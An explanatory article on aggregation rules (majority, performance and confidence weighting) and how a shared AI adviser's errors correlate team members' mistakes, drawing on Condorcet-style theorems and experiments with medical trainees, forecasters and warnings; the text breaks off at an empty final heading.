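# Whether majority voting and weighted voting protect a team whose members are misled by AI errors

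## How separate answers become a team answer

An aggregation rule is a fixed procedure for turning several people's answers into one team answer. Researchers use such rules to combine doctors' diagnoses, and companies use them to combine the labels that paid annotators give to images and texts. The most familiar rule is the majority vote, which can make a team more accurate than any of its members because the others usually outvote a member who is wrong. That advantage depends on the members making different mistakes. When they all consult the same artificial intelligence (AI) system first, one wrong output can mislead many of them on the same question.

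Eight drone operators might each have to decide whether an object on the ground is a target. As the object comes into view, a marker appears over it, red if an AI has classified the object as a target and blue if it has not. Each operator then presses a button and rates their confidence from 0 to 100, without hearing from the other seven. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) reports a virtual-reality experiment of this kind. The researchers formed simulated teams afterwards from the recorded answers of people who had worked alone.

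The colored marker is an AI cue, meaning an answer or hint from an AI system that a team member sees before answering. A blue marker over a real target is a misleading cue because it points to the wrong answer, whether by accident or design. All eight operators see it, so their answers have a common source even though they have not influenced one another.

### Three aggregation rules

Majority voting gives each member one vote. Performance weighting gives more weight to members who have been more accurate in the past, so a member's weight changes little from one question to the next. Confidence weighting gives members more weight on questions where they say they are more confident, so the weights change with every question.

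*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with three students who judge a criminal case. Student 1 thinks the suspect is innocent and is 76% confident. Students 2 and 3 think the suspect is guilty, but each is only 51% confident. To apply performance weighting as well, suppose Student 1 was right in 60% of earlier cases and Students 2 and 3 were each right in 75%. The weights below come from a formula explained later.

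| Rule | Student 1 (innocent) | Student 2 (guilty) | Student 3 (guilty) | Team answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | Guilty, 2 to 1 |
| Performance weighting | 0.41 | 1.10 | 1.10 | Guilty, 2.20 to 0.41 |
| Confidence weighting | 1.15 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Innocent, 1.15 to 0.08 |

The two weighted votes disagree because one uses each student's past record, which shows how good the student usually is, and the other uses the student's confidence in this case. A student with a mediocre record may be confident because they noticed something decisive, or may just feel sure.

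Real discussions seem to resemble confidence weighting more than majority voting. Meyen and colleagues had seven groups of three students watch rapid sequences of colored disks and guess whether a fair or a biased coin had produced them. The students answered alone first and then agreed on a group answer. Simulated teams that used confidence weighting were as accurate as the real groups, while simulated majority votes were less accurate. The real groups treated their members somewhat more equally than confidence weighting would, and they were less sure of their answers. The experiment was small, and each student saw a different sequence, so the results apply to groups whose members have separate evidence.

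### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for majority voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. Suppose that a team chooses between two options, one of which is correct, and that each of its *N* members has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly. If *N* is odd, the smallest possible majority is *m* = (*N* + 1)/2, and the probability that the majority is right is

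$$P_N = \sum_{h=m}^{N} \binom{N}{h}\, p^h (1-p)^{N-h}$$

Each term of the sum is the probability that exactly *h* members are right. The theorem requires that members be better than chance (*p* above one half) and that their errors be independent given the truth. When both conditions hold, the team's accuracy increases with its size and approaches 100%.

Majority voting improves accuracy quickly as a team grows. If each member is 80% accurate, a team of three is right 89.6% of the time and a team of nine is right 98.0% of the time, because the nine fail only when at least five of them err on the same question. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, note that a team of thirteen such members exceeds 99%. By the same formula, majority voting lowers accuracy when members are worse than chance. If each of nine members is right only 40% of the time, the majority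 is right about 27% of the time, and adding more members lowers that further.

"Independent given the truth" means that, once the correct answer is fixed, one member's mistake carries no information about whether another member is mistaken. Keeping members apart does not guarantee this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) distinguishes votes that do not affect one another from votes that are statistically independent. A secret ballot stops votes from affecting one another but does not make them statistically independent, because voters may still have read the same witness report or worked in the same noisy room. If one voter errs, the shared evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the others are more likely to err too. Meyen and colleagues give the example of radiologists who all read one X-ray. A poor image can mislead them all, and in the worst case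 their opinions together contain no more information than one.

Errors are correlated when members make them together more often than they would if their judgments were independent. Two independent members who are each 80% accurate are both wrong on 4% of questions (0.2 × 0.2). If they always err together, they are both wrong on 20%, although each is still 80% accurate. Correlation can even reverse the benefit of adding members. *When the crowd gets it wrong* (Orzechowski, Sienkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes conditions in which a team that relies on shared information becomes less accurate as it grows.

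The other condition, competence, can also fail even when average accuracy is high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that a person who is right in most trials may be wrong in most trials where a witness lies convincingly. Similarly, an operator who is 80% accurate overall could be far below 50% on the questions where the AI cue is wrong.

### The optimal weights

Majority voting wastes information when some members are much better than others. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider five independent members, two with an accuracy of 90% and three with an accuracy of 60%. A majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the two best members alone. A suitable weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. In effect, it follows the two best members when they agree and the majority of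 the other three when they don't.

The best weights follow from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. Call the options A and B, and suppose that they are equally likely before anyone votes. If A is correct, member *i* votes for A with probability *p*ᵢ. If B is correct, the same member votes for A by mistake, with probability 1 − *p*ᵢ. A vote for A therefore multiplies the odds in favor of A by *p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ), and a vote for B divides them by the same amount. Because the members are independent given the truth, their factors multiply:

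$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{votes})}{P(B \mid \text{votes})} = \prod_{i \text{ votes A}} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \times \prod_{i \text{ votes B}} \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Taking the natural logarithm turns the product into a sum. Each vote for A adds

$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

and each vote for B subtracts it. The team should choose A if the total is above zero and B if it is below. The quantity *w*ᵢ is the member's log-odds of being right.

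| Accuracy | Odds of being right | Weight (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.405 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.386 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.197 |

A member with 90% accuracy thus outweighs five members with 60% accuracy each, but not six. A member who guesses at random gets a weight of zero. A member who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B.

A member's influence depends on who else is in the team, even though their weight depends only on their own accuracy. Shapley and Grofman show this with three members whose accuracies are 55%, 60% and 70%. The best rule is to always follow the third member, because the other two together weigh less. If the first member's accuracy rises to 65%, the first two together outweigh the third, and majority voting becomes optimal. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), a paper on combining the answers of language models,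 uses the same formula to prove that majority voting is also optimal whenever all members are equally accurate.

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the optimal rule to Nitzan and Paroush (1982) and examine its two assumptions. They regard the assumption of equally likely options as harmless, since a team can estimate from data how often each option is correct. Independence is the restrictive assumption, and the multiplication above depends on it. If two members have repeated the same AI cue, the formula counts one piece of evidence twice.

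### Estimating each member's accuracy

The formula needs a value of *p* for each member, which a team can't observe directly but can estimate from a track record. If a member got *k* of *m* earlier questions right, the obvious estimate is *k*/*m*. But when the record is short, a member who got five out of five would have an estimated accuracy of 100%, and therefore an infinite weight that overrules everybody else. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyze the weight *k*/*m* − ½, which is always finite but makes less use of a single outstanding member.

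Scoring a member's past accuracy normally requires knowing the correct answers. Grofman and colleagues report that members can instead be scored by how often they agree with the majority. This method suits members who answer independently and do better than chance. If their errors are correlated, it would reward members for sharing the majority's mistakes.

Confidence weighting sets *p* to the member's stated confidence on the question at hand. This works to the extent that the member is well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches their accuracy. For example, answers given at 70% confidence should be right 70% of the time. A member who says 90% but is right only 60% of the time gets a weight of 2.197 instead of the correct 0.405.

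The confidence attached to a team's answer can also be well or badly calibrated. In a 5-to-4 vote, the majority has 56% of the votes, but if the nine members are independent and each is 80% accurate, the formula gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, that the majority is right. After a 6-to-3 vote, the probability is 98.5%. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) compared such confidence figures with actual accuracy in 39 human-labeled datasets. Vote shares were on average too low, as this arithmetic would suggest. More elaborate methods, which estimate each annotator's reliability with a statistical model, were overconfident.

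### The AI as adviser and the AI as voter

An AI system can take part in a team decision as an adviser or as a voter. As an adviser, it shows its answer to the members before they vote, as the colored marker does. As a voter, it submits its own answer, which the voting rule combines with the answers people reached without seeing the AI's.

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems as voters in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They pooled physicians' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with those of five language models of the GPT-4 generation. They weighted each model by its accuracy on a separate portion of the cases, but gave all physicians the same weight, since many had solved only a few cases. The mixed teams did better than physicians alone or models alone, which the researchers attribute to the two groups making different kinds of errors.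 When a model's list of five diagnoses missed the correct one, an individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model.

The same AI poses very different risks to a team as a voter and as an adviser. Suppose that an AI with 90% accuracy votes alongside eight independent operators with 80% accuracy. Its weight is 2.197, so when it errs, a 5-to-3 split among the operators in favor of the right answer is enough to overrule it. If the AI advises the operators instead of voting, its error can affect up to eight votes, each of which the rule counts as a separate human judgment.

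AI errors also differ in kind. Random errors follow no pattern from question to question. Experimenters can imitate an unreliable AI by setting its error rate. For example, in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), another drone study, the AI was right 78% of the time in one condition and 90% in the other. Systematic errors recur on the same sort of question, for instance if an AI misses every vehicle parked in shadow. In deliberate deception, somebody chooses wrong answers to mislead the team.

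The source of an AI error hardly matters within a single vote, because all members see the same wrong label, even when the errors are random across questions. It does matter over many questions. If the AI often mislabels items in shadow, members may learn to distrust its labels there, whereas random errors have no pattern to learn. A deceiver can also let the AI be right for a long time and then mislead members on a question that matters.

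### Automation bias

A misleading cue does damage only if people accept it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting contradictory information. In studies of aviation and monitoring tasks, people showed this bias by overlooking problems that an automated system had failed to flag and by acting on incorrect advice. They may do so because they miss the signs of an error or because they believe the system's judgment is better than their own. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which also uses the term, requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them stay aware of this tendency.

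The strength of the bias varies with the task, and the evidence on its causes is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI assistance in pathology, cites experiments in which time pressure made people rely on automation more and others in which it made them rely on it less. Most research links the bias to multitasking, but it also appears in people doing a single task, perhaps because the machine's output is hard to verify.

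The same paper describes a strict way to measure automation bias, by counting the cases where a person first judges correctly and then switches to the system's wrong answer. This leaves out people who would have been wrong anyway, but it requires a judgment made before the advice appears. The drone operators never make one, because the marker arrives with the object. In a task like theirs, researchers can estimate the effect of a misleading cue only by comparing the answers given after it with answers to similar questions where the cue was correct, or with the answers of people who saw no cue.

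## Whether people given the same AI advice make the same mistakes

People who see the same wrong AI cue do not all repeat it, because some rely on their own judgment. How much their errors overlap depends on the follow rate *f*, the probability that a member adopts the AI cue instead of using their own judgment. Suppose a member working alone is right with probability *p*. After a correct cue, the member is right with probability *f* + (1 − *f*)*p*. After a misleading cue, this probability falls to (1 − *f*)*p*, because the member has to ignore the cue and also judge correctly.

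Two drone operators might each be 80% accurate alone and follow an AI's markers half the time. If the AI is 90% accurate, each operator is right on 90% of the objects with a correct marker and 40% of those with a wrong one, or 85% overall. The AI therefore makes each operator more accurate, but they are now both wrong about the same object 4.5% of the time, compared with 4% if they worked alone and erred independently. Two independent operators with 85% accuracy would both be wrong only 2.25% of the time.

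Wrong markers appear on one object in ten but account for 3.6 of the 4.5 percentage points of joint failures. The operators in this example still decide separately whether to follow each marker, but their errors are correlated because both become much less accurate on the same objects.

### Measuring shared error

A simple measure of shared error is how often members are wrong together, divided by how often independent members with the same accuracy would be. For the two operators, the ratio is 4.5/2.25, or 2. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, also calculate an effective number of observers, which is the number of independent people who would all fail equally rarely:

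$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\ln P(\text{all members wrong})}{\ln P(\text{one member wrong})}$$

The effective number of operators is ln 0.045 / ln 0.15, or about 1.63. It would be 2 if the two operators' errors were independent and 1 if they always erred together.

A high ratio does not prove that an adviser misled anyone. People tend to err together on hard questions, and *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes that they may also process information in similar ways. Beaumaster and Schrater found large ratios in three datasets of people who had no AI adviser. Three people who labeled the same photograph were all wrong 39 times as often as independent people would be. The ratio was 2.7 both for people judging emotions in recorded clips and for people forecasting world events. Researchers should therefore compare an AI-advised team with a similar team that has no AI, as well as with what would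 be expected if members erred independently.

### Committees of medical trainees

*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports both comparisons from an experiment on lung cancer diagnosis. At a teaching hospital in China, 336 medical trainees attended a lecture and then a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. Working alone, each trainee then classified the same 30 chest scans as benign or malignant. Half of the scans showed surgically confirmed cancers, and the other half showed nodules that had not changed significantly in three years.

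The researchers randomly assigned 84 trainees to each of four conditions, in which an AI helped during the workshop, the task, both or neither. The AI outlined the nodule, listed some of its features and estimated the probability that it was malignant. It classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly. The researchers told trainees who received its help that it could be wrong.

He and colleagues simulated the committees by forming every possible group of three trainees within a condition and taking a majority vote on each scan. They compared the committees' accuracy with a benchmark like Condorcet's, the accuracy the same three members would reach if their errors were independent. The dependence penalty is the difference between this benchmark and the committees' actual accuracy. They also calculated a common-error score. For each scan that a trainee got wrong, they counted how many of the other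 83 trainees in the same condition also got it wrong, and averaged these counts.

| AI help | Individual accuracy | Committee accuracy | Independent benchmark | Dependence penalty | Common-error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.678 | 0.705 | 0.756 | 0.051 | 47.1 |
| Workshop only | 0.710 | 0.733 | 0.797 | 0.064 | 41.3 |
| Task only | 0.755 | 0.826 | 0.849 | 0.023 | 25.7 |
| Workshop and task | 0.813 | 0.888 | 0.908 | 0.020 | 21.2 |

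AI help during the task made the trainees more accurate and their errors less alike. Part of the fall in the common-error score is automatic, since a group that makes fewer errors has fewer to share. If errors had been spread evenly over the scans, the score would have been about 27 without AI and about 20 with AI help during the task only. The actual score was 1.8 times the even-spread figure without AI and 1.3 times with it, so the errors also became less concentrated on particular scans.

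Errors became less common when trainees shared an AI adviser, probably because the unaided trainees already shared the mistake of seeing cancer where there was none. Unaided committees called 41.5% of the benign scans malignant, and this fell to 13.2% with AI help during the task. But when trainees had AI help during the task and not in the workshop, their committees missed more cancers, 21.6% compared with 17.5% for unaided committees.

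AI help given only in the workshop slightly increased the dependence penalty, even though these trainees saw no AI cue during the task. He and colleagues suggest that the workshop taught them to approach cases more uniformly. Shared training can therefore lead people to make the same mistakes, as a shared AI cue can.

The overall results mostly reflect the 25 scans on which the AI was right. He and colleagues report how often individual trainees disagreed with the AI on the five scans where it was wrong, but not how accurate the committees were on those scans. Each scan had only two possible answers, so a trainee who disagreed with the AI when it was wrong was right. Trainees who had AI help during the task only were right 66.7% of the time on these five scans, and those who had it throughout were right 65.5% of the time. On the other 25 scans, the same groups were right 77.2% and 84.5% of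 the time.

Without the unaided trainees' accuracy on the same five scans, we can't tell from these figures how much damage the AI did or work out the follow rate. The average may also hide a scan on which most trainees were misled. If trainees were right 66.7% of the time on every scan, and independently of one another, a committee of three would be right 74% of the time. But the average would be nearly the same if 90% of trainees were right on three of the scans and 32% on the other two, and committees would then be right on those two only about 24% of the time. Committees can therefore show a large average gain and still fail badly on particular scans.

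A second experiment, with 240 other trainees, tested how trainees performed after AI help was removed. One group had AI help on the first 15 scans and worked alone on the last 15. On the last 15, this group's committees were 93.2% accurate, compared with 82.1% for committees of trainees who had never had AI help. The dependence penalty was also half as large for the group that had earlier had AI help. While the AI was available, this group had disagreed with it 75.6% of the time when it was wrong and 13.8% when it was right.

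Both experiments gave the AI's users a good chance of catching its mistakes. The trainees could inspect the whole scan, and the most accurate of them won a cash prize. People who see only the AI's answer, or have little reason to check it, may catch fewer mistakes.

### Forecasters and their sources

Forecasting platforms offer a test outside the laboratory because their users can all consult the same few language models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined whether the models make similar errors and whether those errors have spread to people. Its data came from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events.

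Spiro had three now-outdated models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. A model's error on a question was its forecast probability of "yes" minus the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Excluding the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training did not lower the correlation. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

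The correlation of 0.77 is partly a result of how Spiro measured errors. Both models' errors on a question are calculated from the same outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors. The models' shared tendency to expect "yes" is clearer evidence that switching between them would not have removed the bias.

To see whether the models had influenced people, Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. He compared the Metaculus community's last forecast before that month with its first forecast after the start of February 2023. The forecasts had moved toward the models' answers, but they had also moved toward the truth, as forecasts usually do when news arrives. After Spiro adjusted for this, the community had moved only an extra 0.23 points toward the models for every 10 points between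 the models' answers and its earlier forecast, and this effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.36).

This is weak evidence that people resist the models' bias. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It covered the first months after ChatGPT's release, when few forecasters may have been using it, and tested models that came later. Metaculus takes the median of its users' forecasts, which would hardly move if a minority of them copied an AI. These users were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

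Spiro also compared the errors by topic and found that, even before ChatGPT, the community's errors resembled those of the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. He suggests that the models learned human biases from their training data. If so, consulting them would reinforce mistakes that people already share, although five topics are too few to establish this.

The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, provides better evidence that people who share information make the same forecasting errors. It placed some participants in teams whose members could see one another's forecasts. Beaumaster and Schrater first estimated how often two forecasters should both be wrong, given their accuracy and the difficulty of each question. Pairs on the same team were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams in the same year. For groups of three, the figure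 was 1.21.

The project also randomly assigned forecasters to different kinds of training. Forecasters with the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than forecasters with different training. Teammates seem to have made the same mistakes because they saw the same forecasts, and an AI cue would affect a team in the same way. Training can sometimes align errors too, as in the medical workshops. The comparison between teams is less certain than the one between kinds of training, because the project may not have assigned people to teams at random.

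### Wrong information from other people

Experiments on wrong information from other people provide a precedent for misleading AI cues. Jayles, Escobedo and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of incorrect social information on collective wisdom in human groups*, asked 180 people to estimate 32 quantities, such as the population of a city or the number of objects in a picture. Each person gave an estimate, saw either one earlier estimate or the average of three, then answered again. In some conditions, the researchers had secretly inserted false estimates, which made up 20% or 43% of the sequence of earlier estimates.

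About 91% of people either kept their own estimate or moved only part of the way toward the number they saw. People tend to underestimate large quantities, so numbers that were too high often brought their answers closer to the truth. A model in *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups* (Jayles, Kim and colleagues, 2017) had predicted this effect. Numbers that were too low reinforced this bias toward underestimation and quickly made individual answers worse.

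The cancer trainees may have benefited in a similar way, since their AI countered a shared tendency to see malignancy. But a trainee or drone operator must choose between two answers, so they cannot move only partway toward a wrong cue.

*Earlier social information has a stronger influence on judgments* reports an experiment in which people chose between answers. They were right 69.1% of the time without information from others, 83.6% of the time with correct information and 46.5% of the time with wrong information. By the formula at the start of this section, they followed correct information about 47% of the time and wrong information about 33% of the time. They could evidently tell the two apart to some extent, but wrong information still lowered their accuracy to below 50%.

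### Warnings that the AI can be wrong

A warning might lower the follow rate by prompting people to check the AI. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this with an invented disease. Participants decided whether a patient was ill by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in a picture of tissue. A simulated AI showed a recommendation above each picture. It was wrong on the 10 of the 60 pictures that had one particular 60-to-40 mixture of colors.

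In an experiment with 175 students, those who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29% of the pictures on which it was wrong. The figure was 20% among students who had read that 80% of the AI's recommendations were correct, and 13% among those who had read that 20% were wrong. The two messages describe the same accuracy, but mentioning the errors seemed to work better. The evidence for this is weak, because the only statistically significant difference was between the students who had read about errors and those with no information, and only in the second half of the trials with AI help.

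A general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes had mixed results. It reduced errors in an experiment with 198 people. In a repetition with 243 people, participants misclassified 32% of the pictures on which the AI was wrong if they saw the warning and 35% if they did not, which was not a significant difference. People who worked without the AI misclassified 4%.

These figures imply that people followed the AI about 29% of the time with the warning and 32% without it. Even these moderate rates make joint errors much more likely. Two independent people who each err 4% of the time are both wrong on 0.16% of pictures, but at an error rate of 35% they are both wrong on about 12%. Some people apparently followed the AI nearly every time and others hardly ever, so the risk to a team depends on who is in it.

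The warning had a clearer benefit after Vicente and Matute switched the AI off. On the same kind of picture, people who had used the AI without a warning still made errors 24% of the time, compared with 15% for people who had been warned and 6% for people who had never used the AI. Only the people who had used the AI without a warning did significantly worse than those who had never used it. In the cancer experiment, by contrast, trainees did better after working with an AI. That AI helped people with a difficult task, while this one introduced a recurring error into a task people could do well on their own.

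### Several AI advisers

Asking several AI systems could reveal a mistake if one of them disagrees, but when they all make the same mistake, their agreement makes the mistake more convincing. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 260 people used short profiles to predict whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend or whether a person would want a second date. Each participant answered alone, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each 70% accurate, and then gave a final answer.

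Whether the advisers agreed had a large effect on how much people relied on them, while the number of advisers alone had little effect. The table shows how often people with three advisers kept a correct answer when most or all of the advisers were wrong.

| Task | All three advisers wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

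On the income task, people who had been right gave up their answer 79% of the time when all three advisers contradicted them. Those who had been wrong switched to the right answer 90% of the time when all three advisers were right, but only 46% of the time when one of the three dissented. People's final answers on the income and dating tasks were slightly better with three advisers than with one. Five advisers brought no further improvement, and when they split three to two, their advice did not make people significantly more accurate.

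Tsuchiya and Baba took all the advisers for a task from a single machine-learning model, a collection of decision trees trained on the same 500 cases. Agreement among related advisers is weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones. The same is true of language models that share a bias, as those in Spiro's study did. A team that consults three such models may trust a unanimous answer too much.

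### Human and AI advisers

Whether advisers agree seems to matter more than whether they are human or AI. In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to play an assistant physician choosing between two diagnoses. Participants learned one symptom and saw the diagnoses of up to three colleagues, some human and some AI. The symptom and each colleague's diagnosis each had a 66.7% chance of pointing to the correct disease, and each colleague had independent information.

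Because all the evidence was equally reliable, Bayes' rule would give each piece the same weight. The researchers estimated the weights people actually used, on a scale where 1 is the weight under Bayes' rule. People gave human advice a weight of 1.00 and AI advice 0.87, a small but statistically significant difference. They gave the symptom a weight of 1.41, so they relied too much on what they had learned themselves.

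The preference for human advice disappeared in a second study, where 50 people saw advisers of different accuracy. Human and AI advice both had a weight of 0.30, so people made far too little use of either, but they did pay attention to the accuracy figures. When three advisers disagreed with one adviser of the other kind, people sided with the three about 75% of the time if the three were more accurate and about 32% of the time if they were less accurate. These rates were almost the same whether the three were humans or AIs.

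## Majority voting when everyone has the same adviser

A majority vote usually corrects mistakes that members make separately. Whether it corrects a mistake they have copied from an AI depends on how often they copy, and a simple model shows the limit. As before, *p* is a member's accuracy when working alone and *f* is the follow rate, while *a* is the probability that the AI is right. A member is right with probability *f* + (1 − *f*)*p* after a correct cue and (1 − *f*)*p* after a misleading one. In the model, each member decides separately whether to follow the AI and what to answer otherwise, so members act independently given the truth and the cue.

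On any one question, the team is then an ordinary Condorcet jury whose members all have one of two accuracies, depending on whether the AI is right. If *P*ₙ(*x*) is the probability that a majority of *N* members is right when each is right with probability *x*, the team's overall accuracy is

$$a\,P_N\big(f+(1-f)p\big) + (1-a)\,P_N\big((1-f)p\big)$$

Correct cues cause no trouble, since they make members more accurate than they were alone. After a misleading cue, a larger team does better only if each member is still right more than half the time, so that (1 − *f*)*p* > ½. Solving for *f* gives the threshold

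$$f^* = 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

The threshold is 0.167 for members who are 60% accurate alone, 0.375 for members who are 80% accurate, and 0.444 for members who are 90% accurate. It can never exceed 0.5, because the majority is wrong when most members copy a wrong answer, even if all of them would have been right alone.

Below the threshold, a large enough team is almost always right, even when the AI is wrong. Above it, each pair of members added makes the team more likely to repeat the AI's errors. A very large team is then right exactly when the AI is right, so its overall accuracy tends to *a*.

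In experiments, people have followed wrong advice at rates both above and below this threshold. In *Earlier social information has a stronger influence on judgments*, people's accuracy when answering alone puts the threshold at 28%, but they followed wrong information about 33% of the time. By the formula, a majority of nine such people would be right only 41% of the time after wrong information. In Vicente and Matute's repeated experiment, the task was easier and the threshold was 48%. Without a warning, people followed the AI about 32% of the time, so a majority of nine would have been right on about 83% of the pictures it got wrong.

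The model assumes *p* is the same on every question, which probably makes majority voting look more reliable than it is. An AI may err most on hard questions, where people are less accurate too. If members who average 80% accuracy overall would get only 60% of those questions right alone, a follow rate of 0.17 is enough to make the majority wrong.

### A team of nine

Suppose that the AI and each member working alone are 80% accurate, and that members follow the AI half the time. Each member is then right on 90% of the questions the AI gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. The table compares this team with one that has no AI and one whose members follow the AI a quarter of the time.

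| Team size | No AI | Follow rate 0.25 | Follow rate 0.5 | Follow rate 0.5, misleading cues only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 88.1% | 84.8% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 91.5% | 85.7% | 31.7% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 94.2% | 85.3% | 26.7% |
| 25 | Over 99.9% | 96.9% | 83.1% | 15.4% |
| Very large | 100% | 100% | 80.0% | 0% |

With nine members, the AI lowers the team's accuracy from 98.0% to 85.3%, so the team makes more than seven times as many mistakes. Nearly all of these mistakes occur on questions where the AI is wrong.

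At a follow rate of 0.5, accuracy peaks at five members. Up to that size, adding members gains more accuracy by correcting members' own mistakes than it loses by reinforcing the AI's. In larger teams, members' own mistakes rarely decide the vote, so correcting them adds little accuracy.

### Why individual records don't show the loss

Each member of this team is right 80% of the time with or without the AI. Out of 100 questions, the AI gives correct cues on 80 and misleading cues on 20. A member working alone would answer 64 of the 80 and 16 of the 20 correctly. With the AI, the same member gets 72 and 8 right. The eight extra correct answers offset the eight extra mistakes, so anyone who checked only individual scores would conclude that the AI made no difference.

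When the team votes, the harm from AI on 20 of the questions outweighs the benefit on the other 80. A team of nine without AI already gets about 78.4 of those 80 right, so better individual answers can add only 1.5 more. On the 20, the number of correct team answers falls from 19.6 to 5.3 with AI.

An AI can make a team less accurate even when it makes every member more accurate. If the AI is right 95% of the time and members still follow it half the time, each member's accuracy rises from 80% to 87.5%, but the accuracy of a nine-member team falls from 98.0% to 96.2%. The team was already more accurate than the AI, and copying the AI pulls the team's accuracy toward the AI's. At that rate of copying, the AI would have to be right more than 97% of the time for the team to benefit.

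To find the loss, an organization would have to score members separately on the questions the AI got wrong, or count how often two members get the same question wrong. In the example where everyone is 80% accurate, this happens on 8% of questions with the AI and 4% without it.

### Theorems about opinion leaders

Voting theorists studied the same problem before people had AI advisers. In their model, an opinion leader announces a choice without voting, and each voter either copies it or votes on their own judgment. Boland, Proschan and Tong's 1989 version made the leader exactly as accurate as the voters. In 2012, Spiekermann and Goodin let the leader's accuracy differ and worked out when a large group stops being reliable.

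Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024), in *To Lead or to be Led*, proved a more general theorem. It covers any number of options and lets voters approve as many of them as they like. Voters may differ in skill, and some may even be malicious, as long as the group is reliable on average. The measure of reliability is a margin, Δ. Working alone, voters must on average be more likely to approve the right option than any wrong one, by at least Δ. The theorem guarantees that the probability of choosing the right option approaches 100% as the group grows, provided that

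$$f < \frac{\Delta}{1+\Delta}$$

This condition comes from the case where the leader backs a wrong option. Everyone who copies the leader then votes for that option, and the remaining voters must favor the correct one by a large enough margin to outweigh the copied votes. With two options, Δ = *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, and the limit equals *f*\*.

The condition does not depend on the leader's accuracy, so the guarantee holds even if the leader is always wrong. It does require that voters' private judgments be independent given the truth and that all voters follow the leader at the same rate. Karge and colleagues use a single leader because that is the worst case. Several leaders who always make the same mistakes have the same effect as one, so a team gains nothing by consulting several AI systems that always make the same mistakes.

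A guarantee about very large groups may be of little use to a small team. The theorem comes with a formula for a group size that is sufficient to choose correctly with probability *P* among *m* options:

$$n \ge \frac{2}{\big(\Delta(1-f)-f\big)^2}\,\ln\frac{m-1}{1-P}$$

With two options and members who are 80% accurate, the formula gives a team size of 13 for a 90% chance of success if nobody copies, 116 at a follow rate of 0.25, and 2,879 at 0.35, just below the threshold. These figures are cautious, since Karge and colleagues found in simulations that even a sharper version of the formula typically gave four to ten times as many voters as the group needed. But a 90% chance of success is still hard to reach near the threshold. At a follow rate of 0.35, a team of nine is right on only about 55% of the questions where the AI is wrong.

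### From follow rates to correlations

Follow rates are hard to observe, but anyone with a record of members' right and wrong answers can calculate how strongly their errors correlate. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) converts between the two measures. If the leader is as accurate as the voters, the correlation between two voters' answers is the square of the follow rate, *f*². In the nine-member example, the correlation is 0.25. For members who are 80% accurate, the threshold follow rate of 0.375 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14.

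If the leader's accuracy *a* differs from the voters' accuracy *p*, the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{f^2\,a(1-a)}{\mu(1-\mu)}, \qquad \mu = fa + (1-f)p$$

where μ is a voter's accuracy after the leader's influence. The conversion lets researchers apply the opinion-leader theorem to data that contain only correlations. It still assumes that a common leader is the source of the correlation, and not, for example, that some questions are harder than others.

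The formula also shows that a majority can repeat the AI's errors even when the correlation is low. When members are 80% accurate alone, the AI is 95% accurate and the follow rate is 0.5, the correlation is only 0.11, but a very large team repeats every AI error and is right 95% of the time. If the AI is instead 80% accurate and the follow rate is 0.35, the correlation is slightly higher, at 0.12, but a very large team is almost always right. The correlation is low in the first case because the AI rarely errs, but when it does, most members err with it.

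### Panels that revise their answers after AI advice

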